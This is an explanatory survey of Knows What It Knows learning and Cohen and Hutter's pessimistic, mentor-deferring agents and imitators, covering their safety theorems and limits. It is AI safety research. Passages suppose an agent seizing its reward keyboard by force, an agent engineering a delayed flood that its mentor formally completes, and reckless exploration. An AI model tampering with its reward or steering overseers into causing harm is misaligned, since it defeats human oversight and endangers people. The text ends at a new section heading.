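# Knows What It Knows learning and AI agents that ask for help

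## 2008 to 2017: learners that may say "I don't know"

Knows What It Knows (KWIK) learning is a model of machine learning in which every answer the learner gives must be accurate, but it may decline to answer a limited number of times. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) to describe what was common to several algorithms in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. From 2020, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others proved safety theorems about idealised AI agents that hand a decision to a trusted human when the models they find plausible give different or alarming answers. The two bodies of work have a similar structure, which is easier to understand in the older one.

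KWIK addresses the problem that a learner which always guesses can be wrong without any sign of it. If the learner also acts, a wrong guess can lead it away from the evidence that would correct it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small map on which an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a destination by one of three paths. Each stretch of road is described by three known numbers, such as [1, 1, 1] or [1, 0, 0], and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the true weights, [1, 2, 0], and learns the cost of a stretch only by crossing it. It begins with the middle path, which has the fewest stretches, and finds that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations and imply a total cost of 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so the agent keeps taking the middle path. It never discovers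 that the top path really costs 12, because nothing it observes on the middle path contradicts its guess.

A more careful learner works out which costs its data determine. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the bottom path costs 14 in total. (The paper gives 15 at one point, but the costs of its vectors add up to 14.) The vector [0, 0, 1], on the top path, is not a linear combination of the vectors seen so far, so its cost could be anything. The agent assumes that cost is zero, tries the top path, finds that the assumption is correct, and can then compute every cost on the map. With d numbers per stretch, such an agent takes a worse path at most d times.

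A *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules or models that the learner considers; for the map, it is the set of all possible weights. *Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is one of those candidates. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a *prior weight*, its probability before any data, and updates it to a *posterior weight* as data come in. The simplest KWIK learners don't use these weights and only track which candidates are still possible. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations.

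### The protocol

A KWIK run goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true rule h\* from H, and may pick it to make the task as hard as possible.
2. In each round the environment picks an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes.
3. The learner either gives an answer or abstains, which the literature writes as ⊥.
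4. An answer must lie within ε of the true value h\*(x). One answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ.
5. If the learner abstains, it sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. Over the run it may abstain at most B(ε, δ) times, ideally a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

Li and colleagues present this as a mixture of two older models. In Leslie Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") model of 1984, the learner first receives a batch of inputs with their correct answers, and must then be accurate on new inputs drawn from one fixed probability distribution. In Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1987, an adversary picks the inputs, and the learner must answer them all and sees the correct answer whenever it is wrong. The total number of mistakes is limited, but nobody can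 tell when the last one will come.

KWIK requires accurate predictions, as PAC does, and lets an adversary choose the inputs, as Littlestone's model does. Allowing for an adversary is useful even when nobody is hostile, because an agent's actions change what it sees next, often in ways that no fixed distribution captures. A guarantee for every possible sequence of inputs covers those cases too. Together, these requirements are demanding. A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses wherever it would have abstained, but converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can increase the limit exponentially.

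### Bar fights and coins

The enumeration algorithm always works when the hypothesis class is finite and the answers are noise-free. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far. If they all give the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer. If any two differ, the learner abstains, sees the correct answer, and removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

The paper's example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner knows this rule but not who the two are, and wants to predict from who is there each night whether there will be a fight. With 10 patrons there are 10 possible instigators and, for each, 9 possible peacemakers, which makes 90 hypotheses. Suppose three patrons turn up on the first night. A hypothesis predicts a fight if its instigator is among those three and its peacemaker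 is among the seven who stayed away, so 3 × 7 = 21 hypotheses predict a fight and the other 69 predict peace. Because the hypotheses disagree, the learner abstains and watches what happens. A fight eliminates the 69, and a quiet night eliminates the 21. If all ten patrons had come, every hypothesis would have predicted peace, and the learner could have answered correctly on the first night without having learnt anything.

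The learner abstains only when two hypotheses disagree. The outcome can agree with at most one of them, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, and the true one always stays. Starting with 90 hypotheses, the learner can therefore abstain at most 89 times before only one is left, after which it never abstains. For any finite class the bound is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to abstain once per group, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

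All of this depends on realizability, because a unanimous list is guaranteed to be right only if the truth is on it. Suppose the bar has two instigators, which none of the 90 hypotheses allows for. The learner abstains only when some candidates predict a fight and others predict peace, so some candidate survives whatever happens, and the list never runs empty to reveal the error. After at most 89 abstentions, the survivors agree on every group that comes in. The learner then answers every time, and because the protocol shows it outcomes only when it abstains, any wrong answers go uncorrected. With more than two possible answers, the list can run empty, which at least exposes the error. The definition permits uncorrected wrong answers here, because Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the truth lies outside H, and waive only the accuracy requirement. They left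 the unrealizable case as an open problem.

The hypothesis class can also be infinite. If the unknown is a point in the plane and the learner must predict its distance from any given point, three abstentions are enough, because three circles whose centres do not lie on one line meet in at most one place. Learning from noisy feedback takes more abstentions. If the learner must estimate a biased coin's probability of heads, each abstention reveals only the result of one toss, not the probability itself. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, implies that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses suffice for an estimate within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 50 × ln 40, or about 185 abstentions. For ε = 0.01 and the same δ, it is roughly 18,400.

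Small learners can also be combined into larger ones. Suppose the function to be learned is either a straight line or the distance from some unknown point on the number line. The input 2 gives 2, and the input 8 gives 4. For the input 1, a learner for lines then predicts 5/3, while a learner for distances has placed the point at 4 and predicts 3. Each prediction must be correct if the function belongs to that learner's class. Because the predictions disagree, the combined learner abstains, observes the correct answer, 3, and permanently rules out lines.

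### The price of never being wrong

When learning a rule such as "true if switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on", over n switches, a mistake-bound learner can guess "false" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions to learn the same kind of rule. For 40 switches, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

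Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) gives an even more extreme example. Suppose the rule is true for exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A learner that always answers "false" errs once, on the special string, and then knows the rule. A learner that must never err cannot answer "false" to any new string, since it might be the special one, and can end up abstaining 2ⁿ − 1 times to avoid a single error.

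So Sayedi and colleagues allowed a few errors. With one permitted mistake, their learner counts how many remaining candidates predict each answer. If the minority has fewer than √|H| candidates, the learner gives the majority's answer; otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the mistake removes at least √|H| candidates, so there can be at most √|H| of them. If the learner makes its mistake, fewer than √|H| candidates remain, and enumeration can settle those with fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces this to about √(2|H|). In the bar example, that means about 13 abstentions, where enumeration might need 89.

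The same arithmetic solves an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have two eggs to break. With k mistakes allowed, the bound becomes (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, the worst case falls from 999,999 abstentions with no mistakes to about 1,400 with one, 300 with two and 126 with three. The general algorithm has to go through the hypotheses one by one, which is impractical when there are exponentially many, but Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions for some classes.

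Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, provided that the learner sees the correct answer every round. In fraud detection or medical diagnosis, the penalty for a mistake is high but finite. Zhang and Chaudhuri had these applications in mind in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), with a person examining the doubtful cases more closely.

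Li and colleagues had asked for a way to measure how hard a class is for a KWIK learner, and Zhang and Chaudhuri supplied one for yes-or-no classification. They treat learning as a game against an adversary who picks each input and its label. The extended Littlestone's dimension of a class is the largest number of rounds in which the adversary can force a mistake or an abstention when the learner is allowed at most k mistakes. Their algorithm achieves that number, which is the best any deterministic learner can do in the worst case. Setting k to zero gives the best possible KWIK bound.

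### Exploring alone, and with a teacher

In reinforcement learning, abstentions were first used to prompt exploration. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, estimates each of these probabilities separately and marks an estimate as known once the agent has made enough observations. Where an estimate is still unknown, Rmax plans as though the action led to the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards actions it has tried too little. Either the agent does well or it gains data about an unknown. Because the number of unknowns is limited, the number of steps on which the agent does badly has a polynomial bound.

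Li and colleagues recognised a KWIK learner at the core of this, with one coin learner for every combination of state, action and next state. For n states and m actions, the learner abstains on the order of (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ) times. When it abstains, the agent finds out what an action does by trying it, not by asking a person. This suits a simulated maze but not a world where one action can do lasting harm. The agents of 2020 instead treat the unknown as dangerous.

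*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) introduced a human teacher. Some things are impractical for an agent to discover alone. An agent might try 2ⁿ combinations to open a combination lock with n binary settings, whereas a teacher could demonstrate the right one once. But a teacher who demonstrates everything wastes effort on things the agent could easily have explored itself.

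Walsh and colleagues' agent combines KWIK with mistake-bound learning. Where it abstains, it explores on its own, as Rmax does. For lock-like concepts, it makes the pessimistic assumption that an untested combination will fail, which may be a mistake. Before each episode, the agent reports how much reward it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if this is below the teacher's own expected reward by more than a set margin. Such a gap shows that the agent undervalues some course of action, so a demonstration is sure to be informative. The number of demonstrations therefore depends on how many pessimistic mistakes the agent makes, not on how much there is to learn.

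They tried this on a simulated block-stacking task in which the agent had to learn the conditions each action requires and how reliably it works. Some versions of an action succeeded 80% of the time and others 20%. A pure KWIK agent expected so much reward that the teacher never stepped in, and it spent exponentially long testing possible conditions. A pure mistake-bound agent kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes, long after it had learnt the conditions. The combined agent normally needed one demonstration and worked out the reliabilities by itself; in 30 trials it received a later demonstration only twice. In a second task, with a monster to hunt and berries to pick, the teacher knew how to hunt but ignored the berries. The combined agent found the berries alone, learnt hunting from the teacher, and ended up with a better policy than the teacher's.

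Under this scheme, the teacher helps the agent when it expects too little, but lets it learn from its own mistakes when it expects too much. Walsh and colleagues assume that the teacher's time is far more valuable than the agent's, which is surely true in a block-stacking simulation. But this would be a poor rule for an agent whose overconfidence could hurt somebody.

### Ambiguity as a safety problem

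KWIK appealed to AI safety researchers because it guaranteed no mistakes at all. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, set out eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In that agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues sought assurances that a system would make zero significant mistakes after some period, and they cited KWIK as a precedent.

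The first of the eight problems, "inductive ambiguity identification", was to get a system to notice when its training data leave the right answer open, and to ask a person only then. Taylor and colleagues explain it with an often-repeated parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learnt to detect brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis for tank type and another for brightness would find that the two gave different labels for a bright picture of an American tank, so it would abstain and leave the label to a human.

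Other methods gave weaker guarantees. Most work on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, assumes that future inputs resemble the training data. Taylor and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a tank classifier as soon as the Soviets hear about it and start disguising their tanks. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels, can guarantee that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is not enough when a single error is a disaster. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same criticism of standard learning theory and illustrates the KWIK alternative with 100 experts. The learner consults every expert with a good record so far. If their predictions are within ε of each other, it outputs one of them. Otherwise, it asks the human and updates the experts'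 records.

Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, returned to the problem in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk that MIRI posted in 2017. Taylor's example was a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs and then shown a wild cat. The training data do not determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat, so the classifier ought to flag the picture as ambiguous. Taylor then named two limits of KWIK. It works only for very simple model classes, such as small finite sets or low-dimensional linear rules, which are far simpler than neural networks. It also assumes realizability, but the real world will not be in the hypothesis class, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head."

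Attempts to drop realizability while keeping the rest of KWIK had not gone well. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowed the best hypothesis to be slightly wrong. They found that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient agent, but that learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues point out that for linear rules, the number of labels a person must supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that if the truth may depart from some hypothesis on up to l examples, there are finite classes for which every learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes, so allowing even one exception rules out the zero-mistake guarantee for those classes.

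Taylor's own approach was Bayesian. Let Q be the system's prior over rules f, which is wrong in some way, and let P be an unknown "true" prior. The aim is for a system that has only Q to do almost as well, on average over P, as one that has P. This is impossible for arbitrary Q, so Taylor added a "grain of truth" condition, which requires that, for some constant k, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. If k is 100 and P gives a rule probability one half, Q must give it at least 0.005. This means Q is a mixture in which P has a share of 1/k, but the system cannot tell which part of the mixture is P.

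This requirement is weaker than requiring the exact truth to be on a short list, because a very broad prior can meet it if k is large. It is still a form of realizability, because if P allows a rule to which Q gives probability zero, no k is large enough. Taylor described the work as unfinished, with initial results suggesting that a system could perform well and avoid catastrophe in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning, where the system predicts one label after another.

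## 2020: an agent that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor

Taylor's unfinished scheme was mainly about prediction, but an agent that acts must also decide how much to explore. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that in a dangerous world, an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour will eventually try everything, including whatever destroys it.

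Their result concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the most that any agent could earn from the same position. This standard is modest, since even an agent in an inescapable pit meets it if nothing it could do there would earn more. Cohen and colleagues did not make an assumption common in reinforcement learning, that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

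Suppose an agent has endless opportunities to press a button but stops for good after three presses. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the fourth press, then pay the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would act the same in both and never get that reward in the second. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses, and it applies to every computable sequence of actions. The argument fails if the real environment already offers near-maximal reward forever, because the agent would then be missing nothing. Rmax's optimism about the unknown drives exploration in a similar way, but only until a limited number of unknowns run out.

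If a sequence of actions has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, repeating it forever makes destruction certain. The agent survives only if it permanently loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because any agent that can do much in the real world can also destroy itself. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped.

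Cohen and colleagues therefore left exploration to a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy that sometimes chooses the action instead of the agent. They proved that their agent, Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor. But when Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, so it can still choose a plan that is probably excellent but possibly disastrous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a mentor and also plans for the worst.

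### Planning for the worst case

The agent is a Bayesian learner with a countable set of *world-models*, each a candidate account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. The set may be broad enough to include every environment that a program could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in a world-model is the future reward that the model predicts under that policy, with later rewards counting for less, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

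At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, which the designers choose. These are its *top models*. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest value that any top model predicts. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and that highest value is the *pessimistic value*.

An invented example shows the effect of β. Suppose that the agent has three world-models and two possible actions, with these values:

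| World-model | Posterior weight | Familiar action | Novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

On average, the novel action is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.79, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would take it. At β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the top models, A and B, which have a combined weight of 0.9. The novel action's worst case is then 0.8, so the pessimistic agent takes it too. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include C. The novel action's worst case falls to 0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

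### When the agent asks

A KWIK learner abstains when its hypotheses disagree, but the pessimistic agent can still act. In the example at β = 0.95, its models disagree about the novel action, and it takes a different action. It has a separate rule for querying the mentor. Besides world-models, it has a set of mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following, and it updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. If this value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so whenever the pessimistic value is zero, meaning that every plan earns nothing in at least one top model.

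In the example with β = 0.95, suppose that the agent thinks the mentor equally likely to take either action, and that the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. If the agent draws model A and the mentor-model that takes the novel action, the mentor's 0.9 exceeds the pessimistic value of 0.5 by 0.4, so the agent asks with probability 0.4/2 = 20%. The probability is 15% with model B, and zero with model C or with the other mentor-model. Overall, the agent asks 8.5% of the time. If the mentor then takes the novel action and earns any reward, this refutes C, and the agent will take the novel action by itself from then on. If the mentor keeps choosing the familiar action, the agent comes to expect that, asks less and less, and never tries the novel one.

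Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's and the probability of a query approaches zero. Both results assume that the true environment is one of the world-models and the mentor's policy is one of the mentor-models. Any world-model that keeps some weight forever must eventually predict the results of the agent's and mentor's actual actions accurately. If the mentor kept seeming better than the agent's own plan, the agent would keep asking, because the random amount is sometimes tiny. Its top models would then become accurate about where the mentor's actions lead, and copying the mentor would become a plan with a high pessimistic value. The gap between the mentor's apparent value and that of the agent's plan must therefore close, and as it does, queries become rare because the random amount is always positive.

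KWIK's fixed limit on abstentions is a stronger guarantee than a query probability that approaches zero. If that probability were 1/t at step t, for example, the expected number of queries would still grow without limit.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns *unprecedented events*, those that have not yet happened in the agent's history. For any event E that takes little enough computation to recognise, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time. As in the result on exploration, the proof uses a hypothetical world in which some action fixes the reward forever, but here the reward is zero instead of the maximum.

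1. Take the true environment and change one thing. If E ever happens, all later rewards are zero. Call this the doom model, and let w be its prior weight.
2. Until E happens, the doom model and the true model predict exactly the same things. No observation can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
3. The true model's weight may fall through bad luck, but a large fall is unlikely. Doob's martingale inequality, a theorem about fair gambles, implies that the chance of its ever falling to 1/c of its starting weight is at most 1/c. Before E happens, the same limit applies to the doom model, whose weight moves in step.
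4. The top models have a combined weight of more than β, so all the others together have less than 1 − β. As long as the doom model's weight is above 1 − β, it must be a top model.
5. While it is a top model, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst case of zero. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the pessimistic value is zero and the agent defers to the mentor.

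The agent can therefore cause E only if the doom model's weight falls from w to 1 − β, which happens with probability at most (1 − β)/w. If w is 10⁻⁶ and the designers accept a 1% risk, they need 1 − β = 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. At β = 0.999999, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that small prior weights matter less than they seem to, because the mentor could act alone for a while and the agent could start from the resulting posterior. That would raise the true model's weight, perhaps almost to 1, but the ratio of the doom model's weight to the true model's would stay fixed until E happens. One common prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. Under that prior, if describing E takes 20 extra bits, the doom model keeps about a millionth of the true model's weight.

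The designers don't have to list the events that worry them. The proof requires only that the true model's weight not fall too far, and when it doesn't, the bound covers every event that has a doom model with enough weight, all at once. The bound also covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the performance results hold only in the limit.

### The limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event E. Once E has happened, the doom model has made a false prediction and loses its weight, so the theorem does not rule out a second occurrence. If the mentor has ever caused a small chemical leak, "a chemical leak" is no longer unprecedented, and protection against a large one requires a separate doom model for large leaks.

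The theorem also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Suppose the agent opens a valve that will flood a town three steps later, whatever anyone does in between. At the third step, every action completes the event, so the pessimistic value is zero and the agent defers to the mentor, who formally causes the flood. The doom model predicts no reward after the flood, which gives the agent a reason not to open the valve, but the theorem does not rule out that it will. Cohen raised this issue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a post presenting the agent on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The post treats "an action that will eventually cause E with at least some probability" as an event in its own right. The theorem then applies to it, but such an event may be much harder to recognise than E.

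A doom model has to check at every step whether E has happened, so it matters how hard E is to recognise. If the agent's class contains the world-models that run in polynomial time, for example, a program must be able to decide in polynomial time whether E has occurred. The designers need an upper limit on the computation this check takes, but they do not need a definition of E. The post's example of E is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

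A safe outcome also depends on the mentor never causing E. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), includes that condition when stating the result. The mentor must avoid E even in situations that the agent has created, which is harder than avoiding it when working alone. One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows that it is not enough for the mentor to cause E only rarely.

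In that example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor's value is 3/4. The agent's value must at least match this from every late step onwards. Strict alternation would fall short, because if each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, the value just before a tails is only about 0.74. In the long run, the agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time, at every β. An observer judging whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is not fair. This would happen only with some small probability if the mentor chose every action, but it is certain when the agent is in charge.

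This does not contradict the precedent theorem. The observer becoming 99% sure is an unprecedented event that takes little computation to recognise, so at a high enough β the agent will probably not be the one to complete it. Since the event is certain to happen, one of the mentor's own flips must usually complete it, after the agent has brought the count close to the threshold. A mentor who would seldom cause an event alone may therefore be very likely to cause it when working with the agent. The example also disproves a guess that Cohen and Hutter had considered, that the agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. They did prove the narrower result that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that such actions take little computation to recognise.

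The agent may take arbitrarily long to match its mentor. In a world with traps, no learner can guarantee low regret (loss relative to the best policy), because one early mistake may be permanent. Competing with the mentor is an easier goal. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) later proved a rate of convergence for a related agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

Nobody can run this agent with a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by examining every possible future up to some horizon. With just two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible outcomes. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step and the algorithm must be accurate to within 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead and examine 8⁴⁵⁹ futures, a number with over 400 digits. A possible shortcut, described in the post, is to replace the minimum over models with an adversary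 that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Such shortcuts might not keep the guarantee. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that errors in approximating an ideal Bayesian predictor can change when an agent defers.

### Would a safe agent be useful?

Realizability, which Taylor saw as a serious limit of KWIK, is less of a problem for an agent whose models include every program. Apart from computing time, the drawback is that such a broad class contains a doom model for every simple event, harmful or not, including the arrival of step 1,000. Every action brings that event about, so an agent with that doom model among its top models must defer at step 1,000. As β rises, more of these doom models join the top models.

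Rohin Shah commented on michaelcohen's post in an Alignment Newsletter summary. Shah thought that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, and that people underrated this point. But Shah found it unclear whether any method that ignores human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful. If β were high enough for people to be confident that the agent was safe, Shah wrote, the agent might always defer to the mentor.

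Taken literally, the convergence result rules this out, because the probability of a query approaches zero at every fixed β, but it doesn't specify how soon. Suppose a false model starts with the same weight as the truth, and each relevant observation halves its relative weight. The agent can drop it after 5 such observations at β = 0.95 and after 27 at β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. The 22 extra observations take only 22 steps if every step provides one, but 22 years if they come once a year.

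Cohen had conceded much of this in the post. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a β that people could trust. It might never become much better than a human. Ebtekar and Cohen say something similar about their later agent. It cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so its safeguard against unprecedented events may also block achievements beyond its mentors.

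Pessimism may also discourage an agent from taking control of its reward. Suppose that people in Oxford reward an agent by typing numbers into a computer. One world-model predicts reward from how satisfied they are, and another from which keys someone presses. Both fit the past equally well. An agent that acts on the second has a reason to seize the keyboard, by force if necessary. If a pessimistic agent has both among its top models, the worst-case reward for seizing the keyboard is low, because the first model predicts dissatisfied operators. The post suggests that a much lower β would be enough to deter the agent from seizing the keyboard than to give a strong guarantee against everyone's death. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and do not claim that it is conclusive.

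Cohen and Hutter's argument that the agent would outperform a human is also informal. With almost no pessimism, the agent would be close to optimal, and since humans are not, it should do much better than them on most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than humans. For an agent at β = 0.99, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real on the evidence available to them, and hesitantly answer "very often".

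That is plausible at 99%. But the earlier calculation, for a 1% risk and a doom model with a prior weight of one in a million, required β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. By the same reasoning, an agent that pessimistic could count on exploiting only patterns with less than a one in a hundred million chance of being a coincidence, and people surely miss far fewer of those.

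## 2021 to 2022: an imitator that asks when its models disagree

An agent that pursues reward may earn it in ways no human would choose, and pessimism makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an agent that doesn't use reward and only tries to act as a particular human would. They call the agent an *imitator* and the human the *demonstrator*.

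An imitator's errors compound. Suppose it errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator usually reaches. One error can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its training is little help. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the limit on errors over an episode of T actions is therefore T²ε. If ε is one in a thousand, the limit is 10 errors in 100 actions and 1,000 errors in 1,000 actions.

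Earlier theorists assumed that the world restarts after each episode, as it does for a driving agent that gets a new car whenever it crashes. But an agent that imitates a sales representative cannot restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the world never resets, even for training. Their imitator never stops learning and can ask the demonstrator to act at any step. They require only that the demonstrator's policy be one of the imitator's candidate models, of which there may be infinitely many.

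### How the imitator chooses

1. The imitator gives each demonstrator-model a prior weight and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. A model is a top model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α lets in more models.
3. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
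4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator queries the demonstrator.

Suppose there are two actions and two top models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

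If the first model is the true one, the demonstrator acting alone would take the second action 10% of the time. With the imitator in charge, it happens 13% of the time, or 1.3 times as often. The imitator takes the action by itself 10% of the time, and the demonstrator takes it in a tenth of the 30% of cases in which the imitator asks, which adds 3%. While the true model is a top model, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator alone, where θ is the probability of a query. These factors multiply across steps, so after 20 steps at 1.3, some sequences of actions could be 190 times as likely. The long-run guarantee therefore depends on the top models coming to agree.

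If every model is certain what the demonstrator will do, the procedure works like KWIK's enumeration algorithm, because the lowest probability that any top model gives an action is 1 if they all predict it and 0 otherwise. But people do not always act the same way in the same situation, so a single observation often cannot rule a model out. The standard of success also differs, because KWIK forbids errors, while this imitator may do something harmful that its demonstrator occasionally does. The theorems limit only how probable a bad event becomes.

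### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator-model. This model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, because the chance that its weight ever falls from w to α is at most α/w. Cohen and Hutter used the same bound for the pessimistic agent. If w is one in a million, setting α = 10⁻⁸ keeps the true model among the top models with probability at least 99%.

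A small α makes the imitator more cautious, and the theorem on limited querying gives the price. If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, queries must become rare, but they need not stop, as with the pessimistic agent. A query probability of 1/√t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

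Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so halving w can multiply it by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better bound exists. Letting the demonstrator act alone at first could raise w, as with the pessimistic agent, but it would hardly help if each wrong model differed from the true one at only one step, and that step was different for each model.

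The main safety result concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. It assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps under the demonstrator, and let s stand for the right-hand side of the querying bound. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model remains a top model, is at most

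t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because it depends on p only through p's logarithm. (The paper calls this rate polylogarithmic.) Once p is small enough for its logarithm to dominate, squaring p, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion, divides the bound by only about eight.

Cohen and colleagues value the result because, unlike earlier guarantees for imitators, it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. Under that assumption, raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% does about as much harm as raising it from 1% to 2%. But the first change may be far worse, because people work hard to keep devastating events very unlikely, and a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for making an event almost impossible. If the demonstrator would never cause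 the event, the bound is zero, which leaves only the α/w chance that the true model drops out.

### Restaurants for fussy clients

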